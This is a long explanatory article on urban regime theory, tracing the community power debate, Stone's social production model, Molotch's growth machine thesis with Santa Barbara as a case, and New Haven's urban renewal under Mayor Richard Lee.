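# Urban regime theory and governing capacity after the community power debate

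## What community power studies asked, and what they left out

American political scientists developed urban regime theory in the 1980s to explain how cities get things done. It focuses on lasting cooperation between city officials and people outside government, especially business leaders. Its founders were responding to the community power studies, in which sociologists and political scientists from the 1950s to the 1970s tried to establish who held power in American towns and cities. Much of the disagreement between the two generations is about how different stopping a project is from completing one.

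In a hypothetical city, the council plans a convention hall on an old rail yard, and the neighbors object. They collect signatures, force a referendum and win it, which ends the project. A year later the same neighbors want a clinic and two hundred cheap apartments on the site. Now they need the railroad to sell, someone to pay for cleaning the soil, a lender, a builder, a hospital willing to staff the clinic, and a city agency that will stay with the job for about eight years. Any of these can end the plan simply by losing interest. The neighbors needed only a majority on one day to stop the hall, but that majority doesn't give them the land, money or long-term cooperation they need to build the clinic and apartments.

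In *Urban Regimes and the Capacity to Govern* (1993), the political scientist Clarence Stone recounts how small property holders in Kalamazoo who wanted low taxes used a referendum to veto the city's redevelopment program. Open disputes like this one, with an identifiable decision and winner, are convenient to study, and the community power researchers built much of their argument around them.

### Hunter, Dahl and the quarrel over method

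Floyd Hunter, who came to academic sociology after years of working for community agencies, concluded in *Community Power Structure* (1953) that a fairly small number of corporate leaders held the power in Atlanta. Political scientists, who tended to see city government as at least roughly democratic, disliked this conclusion. The most influential reply came from Robert Dahl, who studied urban renewal, education and political nominations in New Haven. In *Who Governs?* (1961), he reported that different people mattered in each area, and he found no single group that dictated outcomes across the city. His position became known as pluralism. It holds that power in American cities is unequal but dispersed, that it shifts from issue to issue, and that elections keep officials responsive even to fairly small groups.

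The two camps also disagreed about how to identify who holds power. Hunter used the reputational method, in which researchers ask well-placed people whom they consider powerful and count the nominations. In the positional method, researchers look at who holds the top posts in companies, public agencies and other organizations, and whether one group holds more of them than its share of the population would suggest. Dahl and his allies preferred the decisional method, in which researchers follow particular decisions and record who got proposals adopted or vetoed. In *Power Structure Research and the Hope for Democracy*, the sociologist G. William Domhoff summarizes the three methods as looking at who stands out, who sits in top posts and who wins.

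Dahl objected in 1958 that Hunter had never seriously examined a range of specific cases. Domhoff answers that later researchers examined Atlanta's decisions and that their results supported Hunter. He adds that in a study of Dallas all three methods led to the same conclusion, though the pluralists replied that Southern cities were unusual. Domhoff took part in the debate and sides with Hunter, but the Dallas result still counts against the idea that Hunter and Dahl disagreed only because they used different methods.

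Other critics thought both sides were looking for power in too few places. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in 1962 that some people exercise power by keeping an issue from ever coming up for decision, so a researcher who follows decisions will miss it. Steven Lukes went further in 1974, arguing that the most effective power prevents conflict from arising by shaping what people want.

Read (2011), in *Is Power Zero-sum or Variable-sum?*, finds that despite their disagreements, nearly everyone in the debate tied power to conflict, whether of stated preferences or of underlying interests. He shows how this happened with Dahl's definition, on which A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. This definition does not require B to lose. A good teacher, for example, has this kind of power over a pupil. But to apply the definition, a researcher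 must know what B would otherwise have done, and the debaters assumed that B would have followed B's own preferences or interests. They could therefore detect power only where B acted against those preferences or interests, and the best evidence of it was a conflict that one side had won.

This leaves out the neighbors and their clinic. Nobody defeated them, kept their plan off the agenda or talked them out of wanting it; they could not bring together what it required. Read cites the political theorist Keith Dowding on the "blame fallacy", the inference that if one group cannot bring something about, some other group must be powerful enough to stop it. A group can be powerless even when nobody is stopping it. Hunter came close to this point when he remarked that almost everyone in a community helps to maintain its existing order, while only a few people establish changes in it. But he used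 his interviews to identify those few people. Regime theorists asked instead what such people had to put together in order to change anything.

### Power over and power to

The word "power" has two senses here. "Power over" is the ability to make others comply, or to prevail against their resistance. The usual source is the German sociologist Max Weber, who defined power as the probability that an actor in a social relationship can carry out his own will "despite resistance". Dahl's formula is similar. "Power to" is the ability to accomplish something, usually by combining what several actors have. In the political philosopher Hannah Arendt's classic definition, power is "the human ability not just to act but to act in concert" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Feminist Perspectives on Power*, 2005).

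Read credits the sociologist Talcott Parsons with bringing both terms into the literature. In 1957 Parsons reviewed C. Wright Mills's *The Power Elite*, a book about the concentration of power in national institutions, and objected that Mills treated power only as something one group holds at another's expense. Parsons argued that people must produce power, like wealth, before they can divide it. He later compared power to banking. Depositors trust a bank with their savings, the bank lends to firms, and if the investments go well the economy grows. Citizens likewise commit to obeying laws and supporting policies, which lets the government do things it could not do before. Parsons's example was the New Deal. If trust collapses, as in a bank panic, the total amount of power shrinks.

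Philosophers disagree about how "power to" and "power over" are related. Some treat power over as a kind of power to, because imposing one's will on others is itself an ability. Others, including Hanna Pitkin, hold that the two concepts are fundamentally different. Pansardi (2011), in *'Power to' and 'Power over'*, argues that they are two aspects of a single concept of social power. Her view suits the study of cities best, because both aspects often appear in the same transaction. When a city and a group of developers clear a district for new offices, they exercise power to by accomplishing something together, and they exercise power over the families who have to leave.

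"Power to" is not necessarily harmless. Parsons could not explain how an increase in a society's power gives any particular person in it more power, and Read thinks this is the most serious hole in his theory. The sociologist Michael Mann used Parsons's idea to reconstruct, speculatively, how the first states arose in Mesopotamia, Egypt and elsewhere about five thousand years ago. The capacity of those societies grew enormously, but on Mann's account most of the people in them were caged, with no way to escape.

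Stone describes a milder urban mechanism. People who cooperate produce benefits that they can share or withhold, and they protect the arrangement once it exists because dealing with familiar partners is easier than finding new ones. Outsiders lose opportunities as a result. Resistance limits rulers who depend on compliance, because it makes their orders harder to enforce, but people who stay out of a cooperative arrangement mostly hurt themselves. They may ask to join on the insiders' terms, and if they have little to contribute they will probably get what Stone calls "small opportunities", meaning particular projects and individual benefits at the margins of somebody else's program. "Power to" thus becomes "power over" without anyone having to win a fight, though Stone cautions that the conversion is far from simple and direct.

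### Why the winners of an election may be unable to govern

Stone starts from the fact that in a city like Atlanta or New Haven, voters choose officials in open and competitive elections, while private owners make most of the investment decisions on which the city's economy depends. Pluralists knew this, but they assumed that government's legal authority was enough to carry out whatever its leaders decided, as long as those leaders stayed popular. On that assumption, elections decide nearly everything, and the interesting question is who influences the voters.

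Stone found an inconsistency in the pluralist argument. Pluralists argued that no group could dominate a city, because compliance is hard to obtain and every group has limited resources. But the same must be true of the city government, which can do little unless people cooperate. This raises the question of what a party gains by winning control of the government.

In his view, a city government can do rather little on its own if it wants to do anything new. Banks and investors hold the money for building. Firms, universities and professional bodies hold much of the expertise, and the organizations that can bring people together to work on something are often private as well. The people who control these resources also have their own reasons to take an interest in city hall. A downtown bank with local loans and property will be there before and after any given election, and it has a stake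 in redevelopment, transportation and taxes, as well as in policing, race relations and the schools that train its future staff.

Some of the obstacles lie outside the private sector. Hochschild (2008), in *Clarence N. Stone and the Study of Urban Politics*, imagines a mayor who wants better schools. But voters elect the school board separately, the schools have their own budget, and the superintendent works for the board. The teachers' union protects its members, courts oversee special education spending, and middle-class families are moving to the suburbs. Even after winning the election, the mayor can do very little to improve the schools.

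Regime theorists would say that such a mayor lacks a governing coalition, an urban regime and governing capacity. A governing coalition is the set of public and private actors whose continuing cooperation lets a city carry out its main policies, and it often differs from the coalition that won the last election. An urban regime is the lasting and largely informal arrangement through which those actors work. The standard definition comes from Stone's 1989 study of Atlanta, where a coalition of business leaders and middle-class Black residents governed for decades. He defined a regime as "the informal arrangements by which public bodies and private interests function together" to make and carry out governing decisions. Governing capacity is the ability to assemble and keep the resources that a policy agenda requires.

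Capacity in this sense depends on the agenda. A city needs many more partners to rebuild its center than it does just to collect the garbage and keep taxes low. Stone argues that a coalition lasts only if its members can bring together enough resources to carry out their agenda. If they cannot, they drift away, and somebody else may form a different coalition. He calls this view of power, as something people create by cooperating, the social production model.

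Public office still matters. In *Urban Regime Theory*, a 2019 encyclopedia entry, Smith describes business and officials as dependent on each other, since business needs officials to change the zoning or build roads. Stone also concedes that national governments can usually do more by authority alone than cities can, and that public authority seems to reach considerably further in Europe than in the United States. The gap between winning office and being able to govern is therefore partly a feature of American politics and of city government.

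Stone was one of several founders of regime theory. Smith traces the term and the theory through the 1980s to a 1983 essay by Susan and Norman Fainstein on regime strategies, communal resistance and economic forces, and to Stephen Elkin's *Cities and Regimes in the American Republic* (1987). Stone took from Elkin the idea that a regime bridges the division of labor between elected government and privately controlled investment. Susan Fainstein gave more weight to the economy. She held that political forces are ultimately rooted in the relations of production, though she allowed them some independence.

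### Peterson's limits

In *City Limits* (1981), Paul Peterson forced the field to ask how much independence cities have. A city cannot stop firms and taxpayers from leaving, so it must compete with other places for investment. Peterson inferred that all of a city's residents share a unitary interest in policies that bring economic growth. Some people may lose by such policies in the short run, he argued, but everyone gains later from a stronger local economy. He thought that programs for specific groups, such as the poor, should come second, and that higher levels of government had more authority over social policy anyway. Cities do control land use, so he recommended that, where possible, they hand development to special authorities that can pursue growth without the usual rounds of approval or a public vote. On this account, local politics explains little, because the pressures that matter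 come from outside the city.

The regime theorists accepted the constraint. Stone wrote in 1987 that local actors may "play by rules that they have not made". He never suggested that a mayor could ignore the mobility of capital, but he denied that these rules determine what cities do. Although the decline of manufacturing gave American cities a reason to act, it did not require New Haven to clear homes without adequately providing for the people it displaced, or Baltimore to spend years on its harbor while neglecting its schools. A city in economic trouble could equally invest in educating its workforce. Stone argued that what a city attempts depends on who belongs to its governing coalition and what they can contribute. He thought the claim that growth benefits everybody should be checked city by city.

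Hochschild, who admires Stone's work, points out that someone who favors simpler theories could accept all his facts about messy local politics and still prefer a few sharp propositions that researchers can test. The objection has some force, because Peterson's argument can survive a few cities that made odd choices if most cities under pressure end up doing much the same thing. Most cities did pursue growth, which regime theorists explained by the kinds of partners available and how easily a few of them could coordinate a building project. Sociologists had offered another explanation, the growth machine, a local coalition whose members all stand to gain from more intensive land use. If they were right, the interest in growth that Peterson attributed to the whole city belonged mainly to its landowners.

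## Santa Barbara and the growth machine thesis

Harvey Molotch, a sociologist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, had made the case about landowners five years before Peterson's book appeared. In *The City as a Growth Machine* (1976), he complained that scholars had written a great deal about community power and about what a city is, but had hardly connected the two. He thought land connected them, because it makes some people rich and so gives them a reason to care who runs the town. He proposed that the desire for growth unites powerful people in almost any American locality, whatever else divides them. He used "growth" to mean a chain of events in which new industry brings workers, the workers bring shops, and denser building and more banking follow. He treated a rising population as the sign of this process.

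### From one parcel to a coalition

Molotch began with the owner of a single piece of land, who has some future in mind for it and grows richer if it can earn more. The owner's prospects also depend on what the neighbors do and how the wider district fares. A foul-smelling factory next door, for example, can make an apartment building hard to rent. Owners who notice that their interests are linked begin to act together. Molotch suggested reading any map, from a few lots to a whole nation, as a mosaic of land interests whose holders compete and form alliances.

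Rivals in one contest may be allies in the next. Shopkeepers at opposite ends of a block each want the bus stop outside their own door, but they will campaign together when their city is competing with another for a new port. Because they expect to need each other later, they limit their local quarrels.

Landowners also need government, because ports, highways and airports take public money. They usually seek help from at least one level of government above their own. Landowners in a neighborhood combine to get something from city hall, and several cities combine to get something from the state. Investment is limited, so places compete for it. They offer firms moderate taxes, police who protect property and a minimum of open conflict, and the public usually pays for the extra roads and sewers that new development requires. Molotch admitted that he was making an "extreme statement", but he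 held that this contest over growth is the essence of local government as a political force and more important than any of city government's other functions.

Molotch (1988) gives some of his best illustrations in a later chapter, *Strategies and Constraints of Growth Elites*. Chicago's Mayor Ogden, who was president of several railroads and owned a good deal of land in the city, brought as many lines through it as he could. Within eight years he turned an $8,000 investment in land into $3 million. Around 1900, Houston's leading men persuaded the federal government to allocate a million dollars for a canal to the Gulf of Mexico, and Houston beat nearby Galveston to become the great port of Texas. These stories show that landowners used government in this way and that it sometimes paid enormously. But they are all successes, and Molotch did not count the towns whose boosters tried just as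 hard and got nothing.

### Exchange value and use value

Molotch and the sociologist John Logan expanded the argument into a book, *Urban Fortunes* (1987). It rests on the distinction between a place's exchange value, which is what it earns for its owner as property, and its use value, which is what it is worth to those who live or work there. In *Growth Machine*, a short account of the theory, Henry McLaughlin explains why Logan and Molotch considered land an unusual commodity. Nobody produces it, the supply is fixed, and no two plots are quite alike, so the owners as a class have a monopoly. Since they can't make more land, they do best by getting more out of what they have.

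A hypothetical one-acre lot has ten old apartments on it. Each earns the owner $6,000 a year after expenses, and investors in this town pay about ten times yearly earnings, so the property is worth about $600,000. The council then rezones the lot to allow sixty apartments. New ones would earn $9,000 each, or $540,000 a year in total, so the finished building would be worth about $5.4 million. If demolition, construction and the developer's profit come to $4.2 million, a developer can pay $1.2 million for the lot, which means the rezoning alone has doubled its exchange value.

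After the vote, the tenants of the ten apartments still have the same rooms, the same walk to work and the same neighbor who watches the children after school, but they will lose all of this if the owner sells. The sixty households who would live in the new building would gain use value too, but many of them don't live in the town yet, so they are unlikely to attend the hearing. The couple who own the house next door would lose their afternoon sun, but they might get a very good price for their lot if the council rezoned it next.

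The new zoning is worth $600,000 to the owner only if enough people want to rent sixty apartments there. He and the owner of a competing lot across the street therefore have the same reason to care about the airport, the university campus and anything else that might bring newcomers to town.

### Who joins, and who cares less

Landowners form the core of the coalition. Local banks join because borrowers repay more reliably in a busy town and newcomers open accounts. Real estate lawyers, accountants and building suppliers also earn their living from growth.

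Molotch gave the local newspaper a special place in his account of growth. More residents meant more readers, and more readers meant more advertising. A newspaper company could not easily set up in a second city, as the New York Times had discovered when its California edition failed, so it depended on growth in its own city. But it gained from new residents wherever in the city they settled. Competing developers could therefore accept its publisher as a kind of referee, and the publisher could criticize greedy projects and praise good planning without opposing growth. Good planning can help a city grow, since wide, well-planned roads make it possible to build more densely later.

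Utilities sell more power and water when a city grows. The blog Legally Sociable cites this point from *Urban Fortunes* when discussing the data centers now appearing around Chicago, which need a lot of electricity. A university may want a larger local population so that it can expand, and also depends on the goodwill of bankers and editors. Molotch adds that museums and social service organizations may support growth to please the wealthy donors who sit on their boards.

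Managers of branch plants have less reason than developers to work for growth. General Motors doesn't earn more because more people move to a city where it has a factory. Its local manager will probably still approve of growth in principle, since a town that wants it will keep business costs low and admire large employers. But *Tensions in the Growth Machine* (Molotch and Logan, 1984) describes how, when towns began to resist development, large firms mobilized their branch managers, gave more to political campaigns and went into the property business themselves. This suggests that they had been able to leave local politics alone because the landowners were already producing policies they liked.

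Molotch also offered an explanation for why residents heard so little about this. He borrowed the political scientist Murray Edelman's distinction between symbolic politics, meaning the moral questions that fill headlines, and the quieter process that determines who gets material benefits. People with land to develop go into local politics, or pay for others to do so, because they want to benefit from how roads, permits and contracts are distributed. Once in office they need issues to run on, so they turn to subjects like street crime, school busing and welfare fraud. Molotch allowed that they may feel strongly about these subjects, but the money behind them usually comes from people with material interests. Voters could therefore follow all the public debates in such a town without learning why a new highway was built where it was.

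This is hard to test as a claim about motives. Molotch cited a review of 39 studies covering 61 communities, which found a high proportion of businessmen among local leaders regardless of how power was organized. That is strong evidence of their presence, but it doesn't establish what they wanted. Distribution also doesn't always stay out of sight, since a rezoning hearing can be one of the most heated events in a town's year.

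### Does growth make jobs?

Developers usually defend growth in public by saying that it makes jobs, and rarely mention their profits. Molotch thought the promise of jobs was the main reason working-class voters supported growth. He answered that local growth distributes jobs among places rather than making more of them. Each year the country will build a certain number of factories and make a certain number of cars and lampshades, wherever the work is done. Investment returns and federal monetary decisions largely determine the total, so a city can only attract a bigger share. Workers then follow the jobs, and enough come to fill the vacancies and leave others looking for work. Molotch compared their situation to musical chairs, where moving the chairs around the room does not add any.

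Molotch checked this against census figures. Of the 25 metropolitan areas that grew fastest in the 1950s, thirteen had unemployment above the national metropolitan average in 1960. Of the 25 that grew fastest in the 1960s, eleven were above the average in 1970, as were eleven of the 25 that grew slowest. Amarillo, Texas, was on both the fastest-growing and slowest-growing lists. Its population grew by 72 percent in the 1950s and shrank by 3 percent in the 1960s, yet unemployment was nearly the same at the end of both decades (3.3 and 3.4 percent). In fourteen California areas between 1960 and 1966, growth ranged from 11 to 69 percent while unemployment stayed between 4.3 and 6.5 percent. The correlation between the two was −0.17, far from statistically significant.

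This is decent evidence against promising a town low unemployment if it grows, but it doesn't show that growth has no effect. With only fourteen areas, the 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation of −0.17 runs from about −0.64 to +0.39. The comparisons also can't show what unemployment in Las Vegas would have been if it had stayed small. Fast-growing areas may have had different industries or younger workers, and an unemployment rate leaves out wages, people who have stopped looking for work, and people who have moved away. Amarillo kept its unemployment low in the 1960s while losing about a fifth of its population to net migration, which fits Molotch's picture of a mobile workforce but was presumably hard on some of the people who had to leave.

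Molotch conceded that particular industries might hire locals without attracting migrants and that some groups might be less willing to move. He also admitted that he had expected the result before he looked, but claimed to have at least shifted the burden of proof.

Comparing cities cannot test his separate claim about the national total of growth. The economist William Fischel rejects its implication that where growth happens does not affect the total. In *Rise of Homevoters* (2016), he argues that restrictions on building in the suburbs of large Northeastern and West Coast cities have slowed the national economy and increased inequality. If Fischel is right, a region that turns newcomers away reduces total growth as well as its own share.

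### The opposition in Santa Barbara

Santa Barbara did not fit the jobs argument neatly. The metropolitan area grew by 72 percent in the 1950s and ended the decade with unemployment of 3.6 percent, well below the national figure. It grew by another 56 percent in the 1960s but ended that decade with unemployment of 6.4 percent, well above the national figure. By then many residents also had other objections to growth.

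Some of them had been objecting for a long time. Molotch and Freudenburg's *Santa Barbara County* (1996), which draws on archives and about 70 interviews, describes how armed society men and their workmen tore down a new oil derrick in 1899 that spoiled the view from the shore. In the following decades, civic groups bought much of the waterfront to keep it for the public, and campaigned for Spanish-style buildings and architectural controls, according to the City of Santa Barbara's *History of the City* (2011). In 1969 an offshore oil spill polluted the coast and led to an environmental movement with support across income levels, ethnic groups and, to a remarkable degree, political parties.

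The opposition that Molotch observed in the mid-1970s included young activists, some of them veterans of the civil rights and peace movements, along with middle-class professionals and workers. Its leaders tended to be people whose income did not depend on the town's growth, such as government employees and researchers at electronics firms. Branch managers of small high-technology companies also helped, as did some very rich people who had made their money elsewhere. This is roughly what the theory predicts, since people who only lived and worked in Santa Barbara could defend its use value without giving up profits from growth.

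The city also commissioned a study by a planning task force, which reported in 1974 that further population growth would require higher property taxes and raise the cost of utilities. Molotch, who was one of the study's five authors, cited similar results from other university towns. In Palo Alto, a 1970 study concluded that the city would save money by buying its undeveloped foothills at full market price instead of letting developers build on them. But such results depend on local conditions. A town with empty classrooms and oversized sewers can spread their cost over more taxpayers as it grows, and Molotch acknowledged that growth might help thinly populated places in this way.

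By 1976 an environmentalist group called the Citizens Coalition had majority control of the city government. Residents elsewhere were also turning against growth. Warner and Molotch report in *Building Rules* (2000) that more than 300 American jurisdictions had adopted some kind of growth control by 1975, and that 150 localities in California alone had by 1988. Most of the rules were fairly mild. In a survey by the Public Policy Institute of California (PPIC), only 6 percent of the state's cities set a yearly limit on building permits, while many more regulated the design of new housing or required some of it to be affordable.

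### What growth controls achieved

Kee Warner, then a graduate student, joined Molotch to test competing claims about the effects of such rules. Developers said the rules stifled local economies and made housing scarce, while environmentalists said they improved planning and the quality of life. Warner and Molotch compared three parts of Southern California in the last decades of the century: Santa Barbara and its surroundings, Santa Monica, and the inland Riverside area.

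They doubted that the controls had stopped growth. In *Power to Build* (1995), Warner and Molotch had already concluded that controls do not significantly limit development but let officials obtain more public benefits from it. A strict rule forbids the large building a developer wants. If the building would be profitable enough, the developer asks for an exception, and the planners can ask for something in return. UCSB, where Molotch taught, gave examples in its announcement of the book. Santa Monica required the developer of a 100,000-square-foot office building to spend $35,000 on water-saving toilets and plumbing for an elementary school. A shopping center project there paid $300,000 toward services for homeless people and $150,000 for public art and childcare on the site.

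This kind of bargaining works best where developers badly want to build, as they did on the coast of Southern California. A declining industrial town could pass the same rules and have nobody to bargain with. Even Santa Monica obtained these benefits only because a developer had a project, and only for as long as the project could bear the cost.

Later evidence suggests that controls reduce building more than Warner and Molotch thought. The economist Kristoffer Jackson (2016) followed California cities from 1970 to 1995 and estimated that each additional land-use regulation cut residential permits by about 4 percent on average. Accounting for permanent differences between cities made his estimates 50 to 75 percent smaller. An effect of 4 percent would be easy to miss in a study of three areas, but cities often have several regulations. If the effects compounded, five new regulations would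 reduce permits by about 18 percent, which is a substantial loss of housing but far from a halt to construction.

### Too uniform, too American, too much about landowners

One objection to the thesis is that it seems to explain nearly all cities the same way, although they differ a great deal. Molotch replied in 1988 that growth elites run almost every American city but work under constraints they did not choose. Of the five he ranked, the major one was investment by national and international firms, since a local elite can do little when manufacturing moves abroad. He rated geography as a moderate constraint, and the unity of civic leaders, the talent of politicians and the strength of popular movements as minor ones.

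Much of the chapter consists of examples of elites adapting or failing to adapt. Las Vegas had no port, central location or great natural beauty, but it legalized gambling. San Diego had an excellent natural harbor, but San Francisco's leaders used their influence in Congress to make sure that the southern transcontinental railroad ended in Los Angeles, which had no harbor. Detroit wasted millions on the Renaissance Center, an attempt to become a city of corporate headquarters and conventions as its main industry declined.

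Molotch's later work paid even more attention to differences between places. *History repeats itself, but how?* (Molotch, Freudenburg and Paulsen 2000) traced how two urban areas in California responded differently to the same outside forces over about a hundred years. Santa Barbara County was also divided. Residents of its northern half, where ranching and oil had long coexisted, welcomed the oil industry, while people on the southern coast were trying to restrict it.

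The 1988 reply answers the charge that the thesis makes every city alike, but it also makes the thesis harder to refute. Molotch dismissed laws limiting growth as "seldom effective", and where elites gave in to residents, he interpreted the concession as part of their strategy for growth. If successful resistance counts as part of that strategy, it is hard to say what resistance would have to achieve to count against the theory.

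Surveys offer a better test. In *The Character and Consequences of Growth Regimes* (1997), Logan, Whaley and Crowder assessed twenty years of research on what these coalitions are like and what difference they make. Logan and Crowder then surveyed community leaders in nearly 300 suburbs for *Political Regimes and Suburban Growth, 1980-1990* (2002). They found that pro-growth coalitions were by far the most common kind, though less likely to dominate in higher-status suburbs. So Molotch was right that growth coalitions are typical, at least in suburbs, but wrong if he meant that there are hardly any exceptions. Their effects are harder to establish, because a town that would have grown anyway is likely to have plenty of boosters too.

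The thesis has worked less well outside the United States. Jonas and Wilson (1999), in *The Urban Growth Machine*, collected essays that applied it to Britain, Israel and the European Union, among other places, and reported that such attempts had exposed conceptual and empirical limitations. Molotch had limited his original claim to "the present American context", and in the volume's closing chapter he again defended it as a description of the United States. According to McLaughlin's summary, the geographer Kevin Cox thought that the politics described by writers on urban growth might be peculiar to North America, and that these writers had exaggerated how easily firms can move. Employers in Silicon Valley, for instance, depend on skilled workers who live nearby, and high housing prices can drive those workers away.

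Homeowners pose the most serious difficulty for the growth machine thesis because they own land but often oppose development. Fischel calls them "homevoters". A family may have most of its savings in its house and cannot insure against a fall in the price, so it votes against nearby development that might cause one. Fischel argues that after 1970 homeowners adapted the new environmental movement to this purpose and weakened the growth machine. On his account, many people who fought development were themselves protecting exchange value, even when they talked about trees and traffic.

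In *Urban Land-Use Regulation* (2014), Vicki Been and two colleagues examined more than 200,000 lots that New York City's planning commission considered for rezoning between 2002 and 2009, and concluded that homeowners have more power in big-city politics than scholars had assumed. Scholars had thought of homeowners' opposition to development as a suburban habit. Molotch had noticed that affluent residents can often protect their own streets, but he treated them as exceptions. If homeowners can do this in New York, they are probably too common to be exceptions, and a financial stake in land does not reliably make people want growth.

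### A shared interest in land and the capacity to govern

In his 1999 chapter, Molotch described the growth machine idea as an argument about "the empirical substance of U.S. urban regimes", meaning that American city governments, whatever their style, mostly pursue growth. Stone and the other regime theorists could accept much of this, but they also wanted to know how people assemble the resources for any agenda, including agendas that do not enrich landowners.

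A convention hall attracts partners easily because hotel owners expect guests, bankers expect to make loans, and newspaper owners expect the city to grow. Very few people can expect to make money this way from teaching children to read or opening a clinic in a poor neighborhood. The growth machine thesis can explain why the coalition for the hall forms so readily and why its members may resist spending on the clinic, but it does not explain how anyone would build a coalition for the clinic.

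A common interest may not be enough to get even the hall built. A hotel owner will profit from it whether or not he helps, so he has a reason to let others do the work. Molotch knew that local elites vary in how well they cooperate, and mentioned New Orleans, where until the 1970s old families with little interest in new ventures held development back. But he treated these differences as a minor constraint, whereas regime theorists see them as the main thing to explain.

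The difference also affects what one expects after opponents of growth win. In 1976 Molotch imagined that developers would then withdraw from local politics and more representative people would replace them. City government would focus on serving its residents instead of attracting more. He called this speculation, and admitted that history gave little reason to think volunteers could sustain a reform movement for long. For a regime theorist, keeping volunteers involved is only part of the problem, as San Francisco's slow-growth movement later found. A council majority can refuse a shopping center, but if the shopping center was going to pay for childcare, the council must find the money elsewhere.

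The two theories also disagree about how much politicians matter. Molotch, following Domhoff, held that New Haven would have been just as successful at attracting federal renewal money without its celebrated mayor, Richard Lee, because a politician's skill counts for little unless growth interests put it to use. Regime theorists thought that someone still had to bring those interests together with the city's agencies and keep them working on the same program for years.

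## New Haven's redevelopment, explained first as pluralism and then as a regime

Richard Lee was mayor of New Haven from 1954 to 1969, and for much of that time the city was the showpiece of urban renewal. This federal program helped cities buy land they classified as slums, clear it, and resell it to developers, businesses and universities. New Haven had about 160,000 people and received $120 million, according to CPTV's *New Haven Alder Proposes I-91 Park Project to Connect the Local Community*. Domhoff reports in *Who Really Ruled in Dahl's New Haven?* that by 1972 the city had received $1,018 per resident, compared with $453 for Newark and $409 for Boston, the next highest.

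The first project cleared Oak Street, a poor neighborhood between Yale University and the hospital, to make room for a highway connector, a telephone company headquarters, a hospital extension and new housing. The second, much larger project rebuilt Church Street, the main downtown street, with a federal grant of $13.3 million and a loan of $25.8 million. Lee's planners wanted a hotel, department stores, offices and a big parking garage that would bring suburban shoppers back. *Richard Lee's Urban Renewal in New Haven* reports that the second project removed almost 800 businesses.

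The number of people who lost their homes is less clear. Stone puts it at a fifth of the city's population, which would be about 32,000 people, but gives no source. *Richard Lee’s Urban Renewal in New Haven* counts almost 8,000 people in 11 downtown neighborhoods over 14 years, or about 5 percent of the population. If the 8,000 were actually households of three people each, they would make up about 15 percent of the city, which is closer to Stone's figure, but this is only a guess. Most of the displaced were poor, and many were Black.

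### Dahl's explanation

The program puzzled Robert Dahl. He thought power in New Haven was dispersed, so one would expect different groups to block each other's plans, yet the city was going through what he called "a minor revolution" in its physical layout. He attributed this mainly to Lee's skill. Many residents already liked the idea of reviving the city but were doing nothing about it. Lee activated their support, then bargained over the many particular gains and losses that a large project creates.

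On Dahl's account, business leaders had failed to agree on a program before Lee took office, even under a friendly Republican mayor. Lee had to "wheedle, cajole, recruit, organize, plan, negotiate, bargain, threaten, reward, and maneuver" to win the support he needed from them and from developers, federal officials and voters. Dahl called the result an executive-centered coalition. Lee boasted that his allies, who included bankers, industrialists, union leaders and intellectuals, were "the biggest set of muscles in New Haven" (Dahl, quoted in Stone and Whelan, *Through A Glass Darkly*, 2009).

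New Haven's redevelopment fits pluralism well because the elected official in charge had to keep voters happy. Dahl admitted that downtown property owners gained more than most, but he saw their gains as part of a policy that benefited citizens in general. He also expected people whom a policy hurt to use their spare political resources against it. Black residents faced barriers in private employment but voted at high rates, and he took this as a sign that they could use politics to improve their position. But thousands of people lost their homes and the program continued, so their votes evidently gave them less protection than his theory suggests.

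Dahl relied heavily on interviews with Lee and with Edward Logue, who ran the redevelopment program. Domhoff later examined the Chamber of Commerce's records and found that its leaders had been planning renewal since the early 1940s. Two weeks after Lee's election in November 1953, five chamber officers invited him to lunch at a social club, explained "the entire program" and promised their full cooperation. So Dahl was wrong to portray business as hesitant. But after more than ten years of the chamber's planning, New Haven had not yet cleared a single renewal site, so Dahl may still have been right that business needed somebody like Lee.

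### The same coalition as a regime

Dahl's assistant Raymond Wolfinger, who spent a year observing Lee at city hall, attributed the start and survival of the Church Street project to four advantages: the administration's technical skill, its talent for public relations, Lee's control of his government and party, and his alliance with businessmen and Yale. Stone bases his 1993 reinterpretation of New Haven on this list.

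Winning an election gave Lee, at most, control of the government. He had learned public relations in about ten years as Yale's press officer, and he hired experienced planners. The businessmen and Yale had their own money and land, which they could have kept out of the project. Dahl knew this but treated these allies mainly as people Lee had persuaded, while Stone counts what they contributed as part of the city's power to govern.

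He also looks at why each partner stayed. Lee got a visible program and a reputation as a man of action, and the professionals on his staff got a chance to make their names. Party workers got patronage, while Yale and the downtown firms could improve their surroundings. Domhoff objects that this list makes the gains sound more equal than they were, since Yale and business got the land and poor people had to move. His objection is fair if the list is meant to measure who benefited, but the list still helps explain why the partners cooperated.

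### From authority to cooperation

The social production model starts from the limits of legal authority. New Haven could use eminent domain to force owners to sell land for a public purpose, but it could not force anyone to build on it. Federal officials would not consider an application unless a private institution was willing to buy the cleared site. Yale offered to buy the Oak Street site. Its president, A. Whitney Griswold, told Dahl that Lee and Logue had said publicly that the project "would have died aborning" without the offer. Other developers eventually got the site, but by then Yale's offer had met the federal requirement.

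Since the city could not order these partners to help, it had to build cooperation with them over years. City officials began discussing Oak Street with Yale in October 1951, two years before Lee's victory. After his election, Lee's team courted Senator Prescott Bush, a Yale trustee who sat on the Senate committee that oversaw urban renewal. When he came to New Haven, they took him to lunch at Mory's, a Yale eating club, and prepared publications for him. Later, when the developer of Church Street pulled out, Lee turned to Yale for a loan of $4.5 million. His cooperation with Yale also helped him find new partners. During the loan negotiations he met another Yale trustee, who was also a director of Macy's, and through him arranged for a $5 million department store.

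Such a partnership is hard to replace. Suppose three groups decide by majority vote how to divide $90. If two of them agree to take $45 each, the third can offer one of them $60 and keep $30, and the group left out can then make a better offer. Public choice theorists, who apply economic reasoning to politics, therefore expect coalitions like this to keep breaking up. But suppose the $90 does not exist until two groups produce it together, and any new pair must first spend $20 learning to cooperate. The outsider and a new partner would have only $70 to share, so the outsider could beat the partner's existing $45 only by keeping less than $25. If learning to cooperate costs $45 or more, the outsider can't make a better offer at all. Stone uses this kind of reasoning, without the numbers, to explain why governing coalitions can last, contrary to theories about dividing a fixed prize.

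People who stay outside the coalition are therefore at a disadvantage. The revised Oak Street plan included rewards for small businessmen who were friendly to the program, but many shopkeepers on Church Street learned from the newspapers that they would have to move. Joining the coalition might not have saved their shops, but it would have given them a chance to ask for a good location in the new development.

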